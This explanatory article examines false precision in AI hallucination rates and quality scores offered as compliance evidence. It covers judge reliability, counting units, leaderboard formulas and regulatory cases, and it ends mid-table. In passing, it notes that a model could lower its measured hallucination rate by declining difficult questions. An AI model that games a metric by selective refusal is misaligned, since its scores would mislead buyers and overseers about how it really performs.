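# False precision in AI hallucination and quality scores used as compliance evidence

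## What hallucination and quality scores are, and what false precision means

A hallucination rate is the share of an AI system's outputs, or of the sentences in them, that contain made-up or unsupported content. Companies and evaluators often produce this figure with software. Suppliers then give it to buyers and regulators as compliance evidence, which is meant to show that a product meets a legal or contractual requirement. False precision means stating such a figure more exactly than its total uncertainty allows.

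Suppose a supplier sells software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, and reports a hallucination rate of 1.4%. A health authority allows such software in its clinics only if the rate is below 2%. The reported rate meets that requirement, but the official reviewing the software cannot tell whether 14 notes in a thousand contain an error or 14 sentences in a thousand, and a note may run to thirty sentences. The official also cannot tell whether doctors or a program looked for the errors.

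In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues used large language models (AI systems that write text, like those behind ChatGPT) to draft 450 clinical notes from consultation transcripts. Doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They rated 84 of the 191 as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

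### Two meanings of "hallucination"

People use "hallucination" for two different faults. A statement can fail on factual correctness, meaning it is false, or on source faithfulness, meaning the document the system was working from does not support it. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that a statement can have either fault without the other.

A draft note of a medical consultation might say "Smoking raises the risk of heart disease" when nobody mentioned smoking. The sentence is true, but the transcript does not support it. In another consultation, the patient says that the flu vaccine prevents colds, and the note states this as fact. That claim is false, even though the transcript supports it. A reviewer who compares the notes with the transcripts would flag only the sentence about smoking, while a reviewer with a medical textbook and no transcript would flag only the one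 about the vaccine.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of "hallucination". *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), reserves the word for content that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and treats truth about the world separately. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict it to confident errors, so that a system that answers "I don't know" has abstained, not hallucinated. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major research conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

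An abstention in a clinical note may be a heading with "not mentioned" under it. The supplier's rate depends partly on whether such entries count as errors, as correct content, or not at all.

### Automated judges and the reasons for using them

An automated judge is a classifier or language model that labels or scores the outputs of another system. A quality score is a number that such a judge gives an output for a property such as relevance, helpfulness or groundedness (roughly, how faithful the output is to its sources).

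To check the supplier's notes, a judge would receive a transcript, one sentence from the note and an instruction to decide whether the transcript supports the sentence. It would return "supported" or "unsupported". A program repeats this for every sentence, and the hallucination rate is the share marked "unsupported". For a quality score, the judge instead gives a mark on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and the program averages the marks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes other arrangements, in which the judge compares two outputs, works from a reference answer or forms part of a panel.

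People automate scoring because human checking is slow and costly. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors and checked 450 notes. Two reviewers compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a much quicker check, used in a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used note-writing software for 7,545 notes. The project team asked each physician to assess 20 drafts on a form that took a median of 38 seconds to complete. Despite repeated reminders, most assessed fewer than 20, and together the physicians covered 356 notes, or 4.7% of the total.

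An automated judge could read all 7,545 notes. It would also apply one procedure to every note, whereas the physicians at Davis rated the severity of errors by their individual clinical judgement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automated scoring is attractive for its scale and consistency. It also warns that automation favours what a machine can easily score over what evaluators really want to measure, and tells them to check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

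Human judgements can themselves be a poor standard for that check. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers use SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries often used to validate automated judges. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies gave their judges scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, had them rate summaries singly or in pairs, and in one case didn't define fluency. Because the judges and the annotators were given different tasks, similar scores are weak evidence that they agree.

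### Reliability, validity and calibration

A construct is the property that a score is supposed to measure. Some constructs, such as body weight, are easy to observe. The accuracy of a clinical note is harder to observe because someone first has to decide what counts as an error and how to look for one.

Reliability means that an instrument gives nearly the same reading each time. Construct validity, often just "validity", is how far evidence and argument support reading the score as a measure of the construct. A bathroom scale that shows 68.0 kg every morning for a person who weighs 72 kg is reliable but wrong by four kilograms. Averaging a hundred weighings or adding a second decimal to the display would not correct the error. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error scatters repeated readings and harms reliability, while systematic error pushes them all in one direction and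 harms validity.

Automated judges can behave like the steady scale. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some small edits to the claims changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others, such as deleting a "may", changed the correct verdict, and human annotators set the direction of the change. With the judges adjusted to a similar level of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Detecting overstatement is a different task from detecting hallucination, so these percentages do not carry over to the supplier's judge. Still, the official could not learn from a consistency test alone whether that judge notices errors.

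Validity also depends on what the supplier wants the score to prove. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match. Comparing notes with transcripts is a fair test of the claim that few sentences lack support, but a poor test of whether the notes are safe to rely on, because it misses whatever the software left out. The physicians at Davis found omissions in 18% of the notes they assessed and hallucinations in 11.5%.

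A judge that reports probabilities is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often hallucinations occur. For example, of the outputs to which it assigns an 80% chance of containing a hallucination, about 80% should contain one. A badly calibrated judge may still rank outputs correctly from worst to best, but its "80%" is not a reliable probability.

### The layers of uncertainty behind 1.4%

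Taken literally, "1.4%" places the true rate closer to 1.4% than to 1.3% or 1.5%. Whether the supplier can support that depends on:

- what the supplier counted;
- who or what judged it;
- how many cases the sample held;
- how the supplier chose them;
- whether the test resembles use.

The figure can depend more on what the supplier counted than on what the software did. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences and reported a rate of 1.47%, while Taylor and colleagues counted notes and reported 11.5%. The 191 faulty sentences in Asgari's study could have affected up to 42% of its 450 notes, if no note had more than one. Definitions also differ. The form used at Davis had a separate heading for real information that the software wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, which another study might call a hallucination. *Beyond human ears*, an article on note-writing software, notes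 that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. Reported rates across medical summarisation range from 1.47% to 61.6% depending on the task and method, according to a review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026).

The judge also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one in every hundred clean sentences, software that never hallucinates would get a hallucination rate of about 1%. Results can vary between runs and between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a language model judge was 86% consistent with itself over repeated trials at a setting that allows random variation, and different judges agreed with one another 76% of the time. Running one judge once doesn't show either kind of disagreement.

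The number of cases determines the sampling error, the part of the uncertainty that comes from testing only some outputs. If the supplier's judge flagged 70 of 5,000 sentences and errors occur independently, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 1.8%, so the decimal in "1.4%" is already doubtful.

What that interval refers to depends on how the supplier chose the cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate for the population needs a wider interval, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the population. Even the wider interval assumes that the test cases represent that population. If the supplier picked short consultations in quiet rooms, no calculation on the 5,000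 sentences would reveal it.

How closely a test resembles actual use depends on the software as well as the patients. The 1.47% hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues reported is an average over 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, each on 25 transcripts. One version produced 4 major hallucinations, and another produced 25. A clinic that buys such software gets one version, which the supplier may later update, and that version's error rate could be well above or below the average.

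Evaluators usually report only sampling error, if they report any error at all, and it is often the smallest layer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recalculated the margins of error for a safety test and for a task of labelling political ideology, adding the variation that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of instructions. The usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected margins were two to three times as wide. In the safety test, terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance, and the part due to the choice of judge does not shrink as evaluators add test items. If the supplier's figure were off by the same factor, its margin would grow from about 0.3 percentage points to between 0.7 and 1.1, and the authority's 2% limit would fall within it. Messing's method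 covers only reliability, so a bad definition or an unrepresentative test would add further error.

Adding questions does help on a multiple-choice exam where an answer key replaces the judge. Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on such an exam. Sampling error is also large in small samples. For example, 41 notes out of 356 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 8% to 15%.

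Quality scores have the same problem. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that automated judges gave to outputs on a scale of 0 to 5. Depending on the test set, two systems had to differ by 0.41 to 1.24 points before the test could distinguish them. The median of 60 improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. A supplier that announces a rise from 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 may not have measured a real improvement.

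## How a hallucination score is computed

To compute a hallucination score, an evaluator chooses test items, runs the AI system on them, divides the outputs into units, has a judge assess each unit, sets a threshold for what counts as a hallucination, and averages the results. A different choice at any step can change the final percentage, even if the AI system stays the same.

### One score from start to finish

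Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarising articles. The score measures faithfulness to the source article, not factual correctness.

The test items are more than 7,700 articles that Vectara keeps private. They cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and the longest are about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Roughly half are simple texts, such as a news article about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as the reference manual for an electronic device.

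Vectara gives every model the same instructions for summarising an article. The model must use only information in the article, draw no inferences, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the article's length. If it cannot summarise the article, it must reply with a fixed sentence saying so. A company that uses one of these models with looser instructions could get a different hallucination rate.

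Vectara scores each summary as a whole, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as a summary with ten. The company's own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares the summary with the article and returns a number between 0 and 1. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes this number as a probability, where 0 means hallucination and 1 means factual consistency.

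Vectara then counts any summary that scores below a threshold of 0.5 as a hallucination. Suppose five summaries score 0.95, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.10. Two of them fall below 0.5, so the hallucination rate is 40%. With a threshold of 0.6, it would be 60%. The summaries that scored 0.48 and 0.10 count equally, although the first is only 0.02 below the 0.5 threshold.

The last step is the average:

hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 ÷ summaries the model produced

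Vectara's formula excludes refusals from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 articles, and the detector flags 45 of the 900 summaries it writes. Vectara would divide 45 by 900 and report a hallucination rate of 5%. Dividing by all 1,000 articles would give 4.5%, and treating refusals as failures would give 14.5%. Vectara publishes an answer rate next to the hallucination rate because a model could otherwise look better by refusing difficult articles. On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, for example, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but had summarised only 89.5% of the articles.

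Human judges also have to decide what counts as a hallucination. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used a set of 750 summaries called FaithBench. Annotators had labelled each hallucination as "unwanted" (the article contradicts it or does not support it), "benign" (absent from the article but supported by general knowledge) or "questionable" (unclear). When each summary is classified by the most severe label that a majority of annotators gave, 396 are unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 free of hallucinations.

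The hallucination rate for the summaries in FaithBench is 53% if only unwanted cases count, 62% if questionable cases also count, and 73% if benign cases count too. None of these rates is typical, because FaithBench uses articles on which automated detectors disagreed. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the definition of hallucination, since the summaries and labels are the same each time.

### How Vectara's new articles changed the rates

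Until late 2025, Vectara used about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Their median length was about 217 words, according to Tamber and colleagues. In August 2025 the best model on the leaderboard, Finix, had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.7%. So many models scored near the top that the leaderboard no longer separated them well, and Vectara switched to the current, larger set.

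Rates rose sharply on the new articles. The lowest was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Several of the most capable models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, had rates above 10%, and Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Vectara attributes the rise to longer and harder articles. Its breakdown of the results supports this, since rates were consistently higher for complex articles than simple ones and generally increased with length.

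The articles may not explain the whole rise. Vectara also revised its instructions slightly and seems to have changed the detector. Tamber and colleagues describe a leaderboard that used the free, public version of HHEM, but the new one uses the commercial version.

Article length also affects the score because Vectara counts a whole summary as a hallucination if it contains a single error. Under the 20% limit, the summary of a 200-word article can be 40 words long, while the summary of a 5,000-word article can be 1,000. The longer summary has many more places for an error, so a model could make the same number of errors per sentence on both kinds of article and still have a much higher hallucination rate on the long ones.

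Vectara runs a second leaderboard with more varied tasks and a different judge, called FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of hallucinations people found in other responses to the same article. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for twelve models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. In the same year, the best models on Vectara's other leaderboard had rates under 1%.

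### Sentences, notes and claims

The effect of the unit is easy to calculate for clinical notes. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, who call their framework CREOLA, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, and the notes averaged 29 sentences each. If errors occur independently, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one hallucination is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ

This comes to about 36% for a note of 30 sentences, 14% for one of 10 and 77% for one of 100. Two suppliers could therefore sell the same software and correctly report hallucination rates of 1.5% and 36%.

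Errors in real notes are probably not independent, since one confusing stretch of conversation can cause several mistakes in the same note. If the 191 faulty sentences in the study came four to a note, they would affect only 48 of the 450 notes, or 11%, instead of the maximum of 42%. The rate per sentence is the same in both cases, so a buyer who wants to know how many notes contain an error needs a direct count of those notes.

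The hallucination rate does not include omissions, because when the software leaves out a symptom, there is no sentence in the note to mark as wrong. An evaluator has to measure omissions against something else, such as the relevant facts in the transcript. The two percentages then have different denominators, so adding them together would be meaningless.

Some evaluators use a smaller unit than the sentence. In FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023, a program breaks a text into short factual claims and checks each one separately. The score is a form of precision:

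claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

The hallucination rate per claim is 1 minus precision, the share of claims that are correct. Suppose a model writes "The patient, a 54-year-old smoker, started lisinopril in March", but the patient really started in May. An evaluator might split the sentence into four claims: the patient is 54, smokes, started lisinopril, and did so in March. Three of the four are correct, so precision is 75% and the hallucination rate is 25%. Another evaluator might split it into two claims, one about the patient and one about the drug, and get a hallucination rate of 50%. An evaluator who scores whole sentences would mark the sentence wrong and get 100%.

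Belikova and Rykov list further choices that affect such scores. Evaluators decide whether to rewrite claims to make sense out of context, and which claims to drop as unverifiable. Dropping a claim changes the denominator. If a note contains 20 claims, including 2 false ones and 5 unverifiable remarks such as "the patient seemed well", the hallucination rate is 10% with the remarks and 13% without them. Belikova and Rykov conclude that results from different splitting rules are not directly interchangeable, even when the formula is the same.

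Evaluators then combine the results from many texts. Suppose one patient's note has 10 claims, 5 of them supported, and another patient's note has 90 claims, all supported. Pooling the claims gives a precision of 95%, because the longer note carries more weight. Calculating each note's precision and averaging the two weights the notes equally and gives 75%.

A stricter approach requires everything in an output to be right. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports both kinds of result for GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on long professional documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, on average about 13 per task. The headline figure, "All-pass", is the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and "Mean Pass" is the average share of criteria met. If an answer had an independent 95%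 chance of meeting each of 13 criteria, Mean Pass would be 95% and All-pass would be 51%.

Requiring repeated success has a similar effect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related questions.

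### Questions that a system can decline to answer

Vectara's leaderboard and the studies of clinical notes compare outputs with a source document. Other tests give the system no document and measure whether its answers are factually correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Artificial Analysis developed. The questions have short, exact answers and cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. The system has to answer without searching the web, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

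A language model then compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply such as "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The formula for the hallucination rate, which also appears on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, is:

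hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the system answered correctly. A rate of 59% therefore means that the system gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and declined or gave a partial answer to the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

A hallucination rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview has an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two figures cannot both be true, because a system that gets 54% of the questions right can get at most 46% wrong.

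The table compares three invented models on the same 1,000 questions. For simplicity, none of them gives partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong | 177 | 60 | 210 |
| Declined | 123 | 240 | 490 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not correct) | 59% | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 17.7% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 20.2% | 7.9% | 41.2% |

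Model A has almost twice the hallucination rate of Model C but gives fewer wrong answers. Model A answers more questions correctly, which leaves only 300 that it could get wrong, compared with 700 for Model C. When Model C does answer, it is wrong about twice as often as Model A. The hallucination rate is a fair comparison between Models A and B because they answer the same number of questions correctly. Model B declines more of the remaining questions and gives about a third as many wrong answers as Model A.

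The same reversal has happened with real models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but answered a smaller share of all questions wrongly. That share equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly. For Gemini, this is 88% of 46%, or about 40%. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, which gives 81% of 61%, or about 49%.

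Published rates varied widely in autumn 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the maximum effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it resembles Model A. The lowest rates on the firm's results page were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

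A model can have a low hallucination rate whether it knows a lot or very little, and one that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published results imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. But in September 2026, on an earlier version of the test, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

These rates also depend on which version of the test the evaluator used. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the firm replaced the test's 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, and corrected ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% on the new version does not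 show that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra.

Removing easy questions that a model answered correctly does not change its hallucination rate, because the formula excludes correct answers. If an evaluator deleted 200 such questions from Model A's results, the model's accuracy would fall from 70% to 62.5%, and its wrong answers would rise from 17.7% to 22.1% of all questions, but its hallucination rate would stay at 59%. Any change in the rate has to come from the other questions or from the grading.

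Grading affects the rate because partially correct answers count in the denominator but not in the numerator. Suppose Model A had given partially correct answers like "25" to 30 of the questions it declined. The rate would still be 59%, but a stricter judge that marked those answers wrong would raise it to 69%. Artificial Analysis changed its judge from a Google model to an OpenAI one between the two versions.

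The firm also publishes a Net Score that takes correct answers into account:

Net Score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Model A scores 52.3, Model B 64.0 and Model C 9.0, which matches the order most users would probably choose. But the formula treats one wrong answer as doing as much harm as one correct answer does good. If the penalty for a wrong answer were five times as large, Model A would score −18.5, below the 0 a system would get by declining every question. The right penalty depends on how the model is used, for example to answer questions about drug doses, and cannot be determined from the test results.

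### Averaging quality ratings

Evaluators may calculate quality scores such as groundedness in different ways. One may use the share of claims that the source supports, while another averages ratings from 1 to 5. Both can present the result as a percentage, but only the first percentage comes from counting something.

The percentage also depends on how the evaluator converts the rating. An average of 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5 becomes 92% if the evaluator divides by 5, but 90% if the evaluator rescales the ratings so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%. With the first method, an output with the worst possible rating still scores 20%.

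Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning that they rank outputs but do not establish how far apart the ranks are. The step from 1 to 2 might separate a dangerous note from a merely useless one, while the step from 4 to 5 might reflect a few awkward phrases. Averaging the ratings treats all of these steps as equal.

The assumption that marks are equally spaced can determine which system scores higher. Suppose every output from System X gets a 4, while half of System Y's outputs get a 5 and the other half get a 2. X averages 4.0 and Y averages 3.5. Now suppose users find a top-rated output much more valuable than the others, so the evaluator assigns the five marks the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The order of the marks is the same, but X still averages 4 while Y now averages 6.

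An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If three-quarters of a system's outputs get a 5 and the rest get a 1, the average is 4.0, the same as System X's, but someone choosing software to write clinical notes would be unlikely to consider the two equivalent. Reporting the share of outputs that received each mark would show the difference without assuming that the steps between marks are equal.

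## How the scores become compliance evidence

A score can reach an official in four ways. A company may advertise it, and a consumer protection agency may then ask for proof. A law may require the company to state its system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A technical standard may set a pass mark. A law may also require regular public reports that include error rates. In all four cases, the company usually calculates the score itself, but who checks it and the consequences of a mistake vary widely.

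### Advertised scores

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patients' data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and found the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals, according to a September 2024 press release from the attorney general's office. The release does not give the rate the office believed to be correct or explain how investigators tested the claim.

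The claim, as the office quotes it, doesn't specify whether it refers to 100,000 summaries, sentences or facts. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number written as a percentage. Even if checkers found no errors, they would need to examine about 300,000 outputs to support a rate that low.

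In a press release of August 2023, a year before the settlement, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported a much higher severe hallucination rate, less than 0.1%, and said that it guaranteed its low rate in its contracts. If the rate was per summary, it would allow almost 1,000 severe errors in a million summaries, compared with fewer than 10 at the rate in the Texas case. A line at the top of the release gave the hallucination rate as "<.001", with no percent sign. As a proportion, 0.001 equals 0.1%, but a reader who took it for a percentage would have read it as 1 in 100,000.

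The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise that the parties asked a court to approve. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, reports that the settlement's duties run through 2029. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculates it. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

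Pieces can avoid disclosing the definition and method if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support the advertised claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). With disclosure, a hospital could see which errors Pieces left out of "severe" and decide whether it agreed. An auditor might confirm that Pieces had applied its definition correctly without the hospital learning what the definition was. Neither option sets a maximum hallucination rate or a method for measuring the rate.

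Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The state can require the company to prove that it is keeping its promises, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024).

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether the figure was accurate.

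Without a common system, each company can decide which errors count as severe. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, counting only the errors that doctors rated as major would lower the rate from 1.47% of sentences to 0.65%, and a narrower definition of severe would lower it further.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The case concerned the tool's accuracy score, not a hallucination rate, but it shows what can go wrong when a company advertises a precise figure from one setting as if it applied to another.

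According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised that its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy, but it had not tested the tool on the kind of text its customers usually submitted. Students in Norway had developed the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took its figure from the results for academic text, but promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. Its advertisements also named Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had used only ChatGPT to generate the training texts.

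The students' results included three figures that matter to the case:

| Text in the test | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic, human and AI | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic, human and AI | Share of all texts classified correctly | 74.5% at best |
| Non-academic, AI only | Share of AI texts detected | 53.2% |

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it compared the advertised 98% with an "accuracy rate" of 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. The figure to compare with 98.3% is 74.5%.

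Suppose the students tested the model on 500 AI texts and 500 human ones, and both non-academic results came from that test. The model would have caught 266 of the AI texts and correctly passed 479 (96%) of the human ones, compared with about 250 for a coin toss. Workado's claim was still far too high for its customers' texts, but accuracy would have fallen by about 24 percentage points rather than 45.

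The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep its test data, its statistical analyses and its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses. A company that had to write down those reasons would have found it hard to justify using research abstracts to support a claim about marketing copy.

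Workado does not have to let anyone else test its products. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the agency declined because it considered the order's requirements adequate. Workado also does not have to publish its evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the evidence on the company's website, but the final order does not include that duty.

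Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order does not require it to pay anything. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement, and each future violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088. In both the Texas and the FTC cases, customers had used the product for some time before the agency acted.

### Declared accuracy levels

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. These systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in some medical devices. The supplier must declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics it used, in the instructions for use.

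The Act does not define "appropriate" numerically or prescribe a metric. If note-writing software counted as high-risk, its supplier could declare the error rate per sentence instead of the much higher rate per note. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the accuracy users can expect. For this software, those might include background noise or a patient's strong accent.

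These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains. A medical device containing high-risk AI would normally fall under the later date.

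Suppliers also lack a finished European standard for measuring accuracy. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards on accuracy and other subjects. Once the EU has officially listed such a standard, authorities presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Other suppliers have to show compliance another way.

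The draft standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's page on the Serbian version, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, lists it as a project whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. The page describes the requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning they apply across industries, so the standard is unlikely to set a maximum hallucination rate for clinical notes.

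A standard on quality management is further along. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 in July 2026, and it took effect in October. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, such as who approves a test plan and who keeps the records. A supplier could follow such a standard carefully and still choose a metric that gives buyers little information.

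Most suppliers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment. National authorities can ask for a supplier's technical documentation later and investigate if they suspect a problem.

As adopted in 2024, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for suppliers that fail to meet their obligations. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. These fines are far larger than anything at stake in the Texas and FTC settlements, but an authority would first have to show that the declared figure was wrong. That will be harder while suppliers can choose what to count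 and how.

### Pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for generative AI services, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means that it is recommended, not mandatory, but the authorities can use it when companies file or register AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

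Most of the 31 risks have little to do with hallucination:

- Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state or the promotion of violence.
- Nine concern discrimination.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven concern harm to other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical information.

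To test a model, the provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, and updates it at least once a month. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider of a 2,000-question bank chooses which risks the other 870 questions cover. If a model handles some risks better than others, that choice affects its score.

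The provider also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some on sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without the second bank, a model could score well by refusing anything that looked risky.

The standard describes four tests of the model's outputs:

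| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
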